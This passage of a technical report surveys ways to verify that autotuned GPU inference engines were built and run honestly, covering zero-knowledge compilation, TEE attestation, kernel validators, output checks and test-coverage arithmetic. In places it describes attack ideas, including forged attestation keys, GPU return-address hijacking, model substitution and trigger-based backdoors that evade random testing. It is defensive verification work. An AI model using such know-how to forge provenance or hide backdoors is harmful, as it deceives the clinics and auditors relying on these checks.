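A cryptographic proof can replace the hardware's signature. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) run a compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which records every instruction the compiler executes, translates the record into equations and produces a proof that they hold. The proof covers the compiler's identity, the digest of the source and the compiled output. Anyone can check it without running the compiler again or trusting a processor manufacturer.

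A zero-knowledge proof can hide private data. Ron and Monperrus do not need this because their source code is public, but a company with a secret model might.

The researchers used ChibiCC, a C compiler of about 10,000 lines written for teaching, to compile 52 source files from two cryptography libraries and 200 randomly generated programs. The system produced a valid proof for all 252 files. Verification failed, as it should, when they changed the compiler, the source or the output, or reused a proof for another file.

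The table gives the results for the random programs. Each maximum is the highest value for that row.

| | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | 2.37 KB | 83 KB |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 s | 0.067 s |
| Compilation with proof | 79 s | 979 s |
| Verification | 50 s | 69 s |
| Size of the proof and output | 2.8 MB | 114 MB |

Producing a proof took about 8,600 times as long as ordinary compilation. At that rate, one minute of compilation would take about six days to prove. Verifying the proof was also thousands of times slower than recompiling the file, so anyone with the source for these programs would do better to rebuild them. A proof would be more useful for a build that others cannot repeat or that takes much longer than 50 seconds.

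TensorRT is far beyond this range. The virtual machine runs programs for a simple processor design called RISC-V, and NVIDIA would have to supply a version of TensorRT for it. The virtual machine also cannot time kernels on a GPU, although it could in principle prove a build that replays saved choices. With such a proof, the clinic would no longer have to trust the hardware manufacturer for the build, but it would still have to trust the manufacturer's TEE to show that the server had loaded the engine.

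### Physical attacks and stolen keys

All the hardware-based designs fail if an attacker can forge an attestation report. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory bus and extracted the keys that sign these reports. With such a key, a company could sign a statement for a build that never took place.

Arko and Asad place invasive physical attacks outside their threat model. Imamura considers this insufficient in practice and recommends that a neutral third party, such as a large cloud provider, run the build machines so that the company has no physical access to them. But the processor manufacturer's signature does not show where a machine is, so the clinic would also need evidence of its location from the cloud provider.

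Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attested builds are harder to attack than services that hold secrets. A build needs integrity but not necessarily secrecy, so many attacks that leak data do not matter. An attacker also has to interfere while the build is running. This argument does not apply to a stolen signing key, which an attacker can use at any time. For that case, they propose revoking everything built on the affected machines and rebuilding it on newer hardware.

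Software flaws are easier to handle because attestation reports include the firmware version. Hugenroth and colleagues discuss BadRAM, a 2025 attack that falsified a memory module's information about itself. An attacker could use it to run one VM image while reporting the digest of another. The attack did not falsify the firmware version, so after AMD released a fix, verifiers could reject reports from older firmware. Hugenroth and colleagues also cite a count of 17 firmware bugs, 3 hardware vulnerabilities and 4 design issues that exposed AMD's confidential VMs to attacks by the host between 2019 and June 2024. All of these now have fixes or other mitigations.

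Rebuilding after such a flaw takes more work for autotuned code. Imamura points out that if the new build has a different digest, the company must redeploy the program, whereas a reproducible build only needs a new certificate. For a TensorRT engine, the company should therefore keep the timing cache and reuse it when rebuilding.

### Reliance on hardware manufacturers

Ron and Monperrus object that TEEs shift trust to hardware vendors. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest reducing this dependence by running the same reproducible build on machines from several manufacturers, such as AMD, Intel and Arm. If all the outputs match, the result is sound as long as at least one manufacturer's TEE is secure, and the verifier does not need to know which one.

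This works only if the builds produce identical files, so a TensorRT engine would again need a successful replay. It also covers only the processors, because every builder would still use an NVIDIA GPU and NVIDIA's compiler.

This may add little to the risk the clinic already accepts, because it relies on the same manufacturers to protect its patient notes on the server. But a false build statement could do more damage than one compromised server, since every server that loads the engine would pass the check.

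### Honest builds of bad source

If source code contains a backdoor, an attested build of it still gets a valid statement. Arko and Asad reply that the statement at least records the commit and packages that went into the program. An investigator who later finds the backdoor can identify every affected build. Hugenroth and colleagues add that the publisher can revoke those builds through the transparency log.

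They also argue that attested builds force attackers to leave evidence. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, the attacker put a malicious file in the release archive but not in the public repository. If users had required an attested build of the archive, the attacker would have had to add the file to the repository, where reviewers could have noticed it.

For an engine, the equivalent of bad source code could be a model trained to misbehave, and reviewers cannot read weights as they read code. A faulty engine, such as the one that found no objects in its test image, would also get a valid statement.

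## Checking the compiled code or its outputs directly

Finding a fault in an engine with a valid build statement requires examining the engine itself, either by analysing its machine code or by running it and comparing its results with trusted ones. Neither method needs an expected hash, so both can work for any engine the build could have produced (the set R).

### Analysing machine code before it runs

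*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a validator that analyses a GPU program's machine code when the program loads. It checks that the program accesses only the memory a security policy allows. Because the validator works on the finished binary, its check doesn't depend on a trusted compiler.

Suppose a kernel adds two lists of 1,024 numbers, using four blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes one 4-byte result at position 256 × block + thread. Blocks are numbered 0 to 3 and threads 0 to 255, so positions run from 0 to 1,023 and every write falls inside the 4,096-byte output. A validator can check this from the instructions without running the kernel, but it also needs the launch size, because with five blocks positions would run to 1,279 and some writes would fall outside. If a kernel reads the address it writes to from its input data, the code alone does not limit where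 it will write, and the program needs a runtime check.

This kind of proof covers where a kernel reads and writes but not what it calculates, so a kernel that subtracted the lists instead of adding them would pass.

Honeycomb's prototype runs on AMD GPUs. AMD publishes detailed manuals for its instruction sets, whereas NVIDIA publishes only brief descriptions of SASS instructions, so a validator for TensorRT kernels would depend partly on reverse engineering.

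An equivalence checker tries to prove that two kernels give the same result for every possible input. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Dubey, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes one that handles convolutions, matrix multiplications and several forms of attention, whether a person, a compiler or a language model optimized the kernel. They show that the checker never approves two kernels that differ, and that for a defined class of kernels it always approves two that are equivalent.

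With such a tool, an auditor could try to prove that whichever kernel the autotuner chose matches a short, readable reference version. The proof would have to treat arithmetic as exact, because correct kernels can round differently. It would therefore miss a kernel that rounds unusually badly.

Triton keeps its intermediate files, so an auditor can match each kernel to its source. A TensorRT engine would be much harder to check because the auditor would have to extract the kernels from an undocumented format and work out which layers each one implements.

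### What a check at load time misses

A kernel can pass every check when it loads and still go wrong later if it contains a memory bug. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix-vector multiplication kernel that copies data into a fixed-size array. A number in the request determines how much it copies, and the kernel never checks that number against the array's size. A large enough value makes it write past the end of the array and overwrite a return address, which tells the GPU where to continue after a function finishes. An attacker can choose the new address and so redirect the GPU to other code.

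The kernel's file does not change during this attack, and neither does its digest. Lindenmeier and colleagues list five kinds of attack on programs that use both a CPU and a GPU:

| Attack | Would a digest of the kernel at load time reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Redirecting the program on the CPU | No |
| Redirecting a kernel on the GPU | No |
| Altering a kernel before it reaches the GPU | Yes |
| Running a different approved kernel from the intended one | No, because its digest is also on the approved list |
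| Changing the number of threads or blocks | No |

The fourth attack would matter to the clinic if a server held engines for both a large model and a cheaper one. The server could use the cheaper engine for the clinic's requests even if both engines' digests were valid.

WarpGuard, a prototype from NVIDIA researchers and university colleagues, records the path a program takes on the CPU and GPU. Whenever the CPU launches a kernel, WarpGuard checks the kernel's identity and launch settings against a list of permitted ones. To keep the GPU's record short, it makes one entry per warp instead of one per thread. The researchers tested it on a small Jetson Orin Nano board with eight TensorRT models and other programs, and report moderate overhead.

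WarpGuard needs a map of the permitted paths through each kernel. The verifier prepares this map in advance and identifies it by the binary's hash. A freshly tuned kernel has no such map, so the verifier again lacks reference values. WarpGuard also does not cover attacks that inject new code. NVIDIA GPUs do not mark memory as executable or non-executable, so an attacker who can write data to the GPU may be able to run that data as code.

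A separate system, also called *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), analyses the SASS at load time, finds instructions that return from a function or jump to a calculated address, and adds a check before each one it can protect. If the destination is not permitted, the program stops.

Of 125 classified artifacts, 86 had no returns or calculated jumps to protect. In others, the closed binary did not contain enough evidence to work out where a jump should lead, and Santos-Grueiro counts these sites as unprotected. The system protects well-intentioned kernels from malicious requests. It assumes that the kernel's developer is honest, so the clinic cannot use it to check whether a company's kernels are malicious.

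### NVIDIA's tools for engines in cars

NVIDIA's safety version of TensorRT for cars restricts the layers and tactics the builder may use. Developers build the engine on a development system, and the car has only a runtime library that loads it. NVIDIA (2023) shipped a consistency checker with the builder but not with the car's runtime, so developers have to run the check before they install the engine.

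NVIDIA's *NvInferConsistency.h*, from TensorRT 11.1, defines how a program calls the checker. The program supplies the engine's bytes and, if necessary, a list of plugin libraries, and the checker reports whether the bytes form a valid engine. A separate function validates a plugin against descriptions of its inputs and outputs. The program does not supply the original network, so the checker cannot confirm that the engine computes the model the developer intended.

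An old bug shows that the checker's result can depend on the builder's choices. The checker reported an error when the builder left a scaling layer unfused and chose an 8-bit format for its input or output. NVIDIA lists the problem as fixed but doesn't explain whether the bug was in the checker or the builder. The builder could then still choose number formats by timing, so one build of a network might have passed while another failed.

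According to NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x*, a second tool, the kernel checker, validates individual kernels written in CUDA C++, and version 11 adds checks on MLIR, an intermediate form that some compilers use. The builder still has to turn either form into SASS, so these checks would miss an error that the assembler introduced.

NVIDIA (2026) plans to add a reference checker that tests the final machine code:

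1. It takes each generated kernel from the engine and runs that exact compiled kernel on the target board, using a set of boundary cases (inputs at the limits of what the kernel should handle).
2. It computes the same results on a CPU with independent code.
3. It compares the two and reports the affected layer if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

This test is close to what an auditor needs for an engine that nobody can regenerate. It doesn't depend on which tactic the builder chose, and it covers the assembler's work as well as the builder's. It might have caught the faulty tactic that a user suspected in the engine that found no objects. But testing each kernel separately could miss an error in how the engine connects them. NVIDIA has announced the tool for safety engines in cars, not for data-centre servers.

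### Choosing a tolerance

AutoTVM's check during tuning is similar. Its relative tolerance is 0.001, so if the unoptimized kernel returns 200, a tuned one may return anything from 199.8 to 200.2.

A purely relative tolerance can reject a correct kernel when large numbers cancel. For example, 1,000 and −999.99 sum to 0.01, so a rounding error of 0.0001 is tiny relative to the numbers being added but is 1% of the result. Many tests therefore also allow a small absolute difference.

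Errors can also build up from layer to layer. If each of 20 layers made its output 0.1% too large, the final result would be about 2% too large, because 1.001²⁰ is about 1.02. Real errors partly cancel, but testing kernels separately does not guarantee that they will.

The choice of what to compare an engine against matters as much as the tolerance. Shafi and colleagues found that AutoTVM's engines were less accurate than the original models, despite the test during tuning. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 71.96% to 70.46%, and SqueezeNet's from 61.32% to 58.26%. AutoScheduler generates its kernels differently, yet its engines had exactly the same accuracy as AutoTVM's for five of the seven networks. The loss therefore probably came from a step both tools share, such as the conversion to 16 bits. Comparing a tuned kernel with an untuned kernel for the same converted layer would not reveal such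 a loss, so an auditor should compare the finished engine with the original model.

A common way to compare the outputs of whole models is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. NVIDIA reports that some object-detection models fall below a threshold of 0.95 on part of their output, even though their most confident detections are correct. These models rank candidate objects by score, and rounding can swap two near-tied candidates.

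For example, suppose a model lists the horizontal positions of three objects in order of confidence. The reference gives 100, 400 and 50. The compiled engine finds the same objects but swaps the last two, giving 100, 50 and 400. The cosine similarity is

(100 × 100 + 400 × 50 + 50 × 400) / (100² + 400² + 50²) = 50,000 / 172,500 ≈ 0.29

The engine fails badly, although both lists contain the same objects. NVIDIA recommends also checking the top-ranked detections or the accuracy of the whole application. With looser measures like these, honestly built engines pass more reliably, but a dishonest company has more room to change the results.

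### Checking a language model's answers

Language models add another source of variation, since servers usually choose each token partly at random. To account for this, the server and the verifier in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) use the same random seed. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the same prompt and the server's answer so far, then compares the server's next token with the trusted copy's.

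In Yuan and colleagues' example, the word "know" had a probability of 49.75% in the first run and 46.64% in the second. Suppose the server and the verifier share a random number between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks "know" if the number is below that word's probability and "have" if it falls in the next interval. If the number is 0.30, both runs pick "know", so a server that returned "have" would look suspicious. If it is 0.48, the first run picks "know" and the second picks "have", so an honest server could disagree with the verifier.

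A single mismatch therefore proves little. The verifier combines the evidence from many tokens, giving more weight to choices that rounding is unlikely to explain. The researchers used this method to detect models with 4-bit weights, which a company might substitute to save money. Within 300 output tokens, it separated these from honest models with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one.)

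A second version, which compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, reached the same level with only two tokens. It requires the server to send these fingerprints, whereas the first version needs only the answer and the seed.

Both versions need a trusted copy of the model, so the clinic could not run either one itself if the company kept its weights secret. An auditor with access to the weights could, but would need to see the clinic's prompts or use test prompts.

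*Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that sets error limits for each operation. One kind of limit is the largest error that the rules of floating-point arithmetic permit, and the other comes from measurements on several types of GPU.

Theoretical and measured limits on rounding error can differ widely. In FP32, each addition can introduce a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a sum of 4,096 positive terms, the worst case is about 4,095 times as large, or 0.00024. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of terms, to about 0.000004. The measured limits in the paper were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. A tighter limit leaves less room for cheating but could reject an honest result from a GPU that behaves differently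 from those measured.

The method is called optimistic because the client accepts a result unless someone challenges it within a set period. In a dispute, the two sides compare intermediate results to narrow the disagreement to one operation, and a referee checks only that operation. If each round halves the range, searching 1,000 operations takes about ten rounds. The researchers measured an overhead of 0.3% on a language model with 8 billion parameters. All their attempts to change a model's result while staying within the measured limits failed.

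A challenge can lead to a penalty for a company that used the wrong model, but it comes after the answer, which the clinic may already have acted on.

### Removing the numerical variation

If every correct kernel produced exactly the same output, a verifier could require equality instead of choosing a tolerance. The auditor could use a different GPU and different machine code and still know that any difference in the output was an error.

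NVIDIA offers this for sums and other reductions in a library called CUB. Developers can choose among three settings:

- With `not_guaranteed`, threads add their partial results in whatever order they finish. This needs only one kernel launch and is usually the fastest, but the sum can change from run to run.
- With `run_to_run`, the default, CUB adds numbers in a fixed tree, first within each thread, then within each warp and block, and finally across blocks in a second kernel. The result stays the same for a given GPU and launch configuration.
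- With `gpu_to_gpu`, the result is also the same on different GPUs.

The default is not enough for an auditor who builds a separate engine, because an autotuner may choose a different launch configuration.

The strictest setting sorts values by size into ranges, normally three, and keeps a separate total for each range. In the earlier BF16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, if the two small numbers go into one range and the 1 into another, the program always combines the small ones to about 0.0043 before adding the 1. The result is 1.0078125 regardless of the order in which the numbers arrive. With longer lists, each range's total also has to keep enough digits that the order of additions within the range doesn't affect the result.

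On an H200 GPU, this setting takes 20% to 30% longer than the less strict ones for large inputs. It also has tighter error bounds than standard pairwise summation. Using more ranges would further improve accuracy but take more time.

CUB currently offers these settings only for reductions, though NVIDIA plans to extend them to other algorithms. Matrix multiplication takes up much of a language model's running time, so the model would need reproducible matrix multiplication kernels from elsewhere, such as those from Cooper and colleagues that gave identical results on three GPU generations.

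Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) built a broader library, RepOps, for their system *Verde*. RepOps fixes the order of floating-point operations so that machine-learning programs give bit-identical results on different hardware. Verde sends the same job to several companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation where they disagree and recomputes only that one. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one of the companies is honest.

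Verde requires exact reproducibility because rounding differences would otherwise make honest companies appear to disagree. The drawback for the clinic is privacy, since at least two companies would receive its patient notes.

Requiring reproducible operators also limits the autotuner to kernels that add in the prescribed order, even when another kernel is faster. A company could not add this requirement to an existing TensorRT engine, because the builder has already chosen the kernels.

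### How many tests are enough

All the methods that compare outputs share a weakness, which is that they only cover the inputs someone tests. If an engine gives wrong results for a fraction f of inputs, n random tests find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This assumes that the test detects every wrong result. If it detects only half of them because the others fall within the tolerance, the auditor should replace f with f/2.

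| Fraction of inputs affected | Chance of detection with 1,000 tests | With 1 million tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | Nearly 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | About 3 million |
| 1 in 2³² | 0.00002% | 0.02% | About 13 billion |

Ordinary compiler faults often affect many inputs, so even a short test before deployment would be worthwhile. The engine that found no objects in its test image, for example, would probably have failed on the first few images of such a test.

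With a deliberate backdoor, the attacker chooses f. The last row of the table represents an engine that misbehaves only when 32 particular bits of the input match a secret value. At 1,000 tests per second, an auditor would need about five months for a 95% chance of finding it. With a 64-bit secret, the same search would take more than a billion years. Boundary cases don't help much either, since the attacker can choose a value that none of them contains.

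Checking real requests sometimes gives an auditor better odds of catching cheating than testing random inputs. Suppose the auditor reruns a random 1% of the server's requests and the company cannot predict which ones. If the company cheats on 100 requests, the auditor has a 63% chance of catching at least one, however rare those inputs would be in a random test. But if it cheats on a single request, to target one patient, the chance is only 1%.

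The company must commit to its answer before it learns whether the auditor will check it. Otherwise, it could use the correct engine for the checked requests and one that is cheaper to run for the rest. The auditor also needs the contents of the requests, which the clinic may not want to share. The clinic could rerun the requests itself, but then it would need the weights and enough hardware to run the model.

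Output checks also can't detect a kernel's side effects. A kernel could copy the patient notes into memory that the server's operator can read, then compute the correct answer, and it would pass every comparison in this section, even one that required exact equality on every request. Detecting the copy requires a check on memory accesses, as in Honeycomb, with a policy that forbids kernels from writing unencrypted data to memory outside the TEE.
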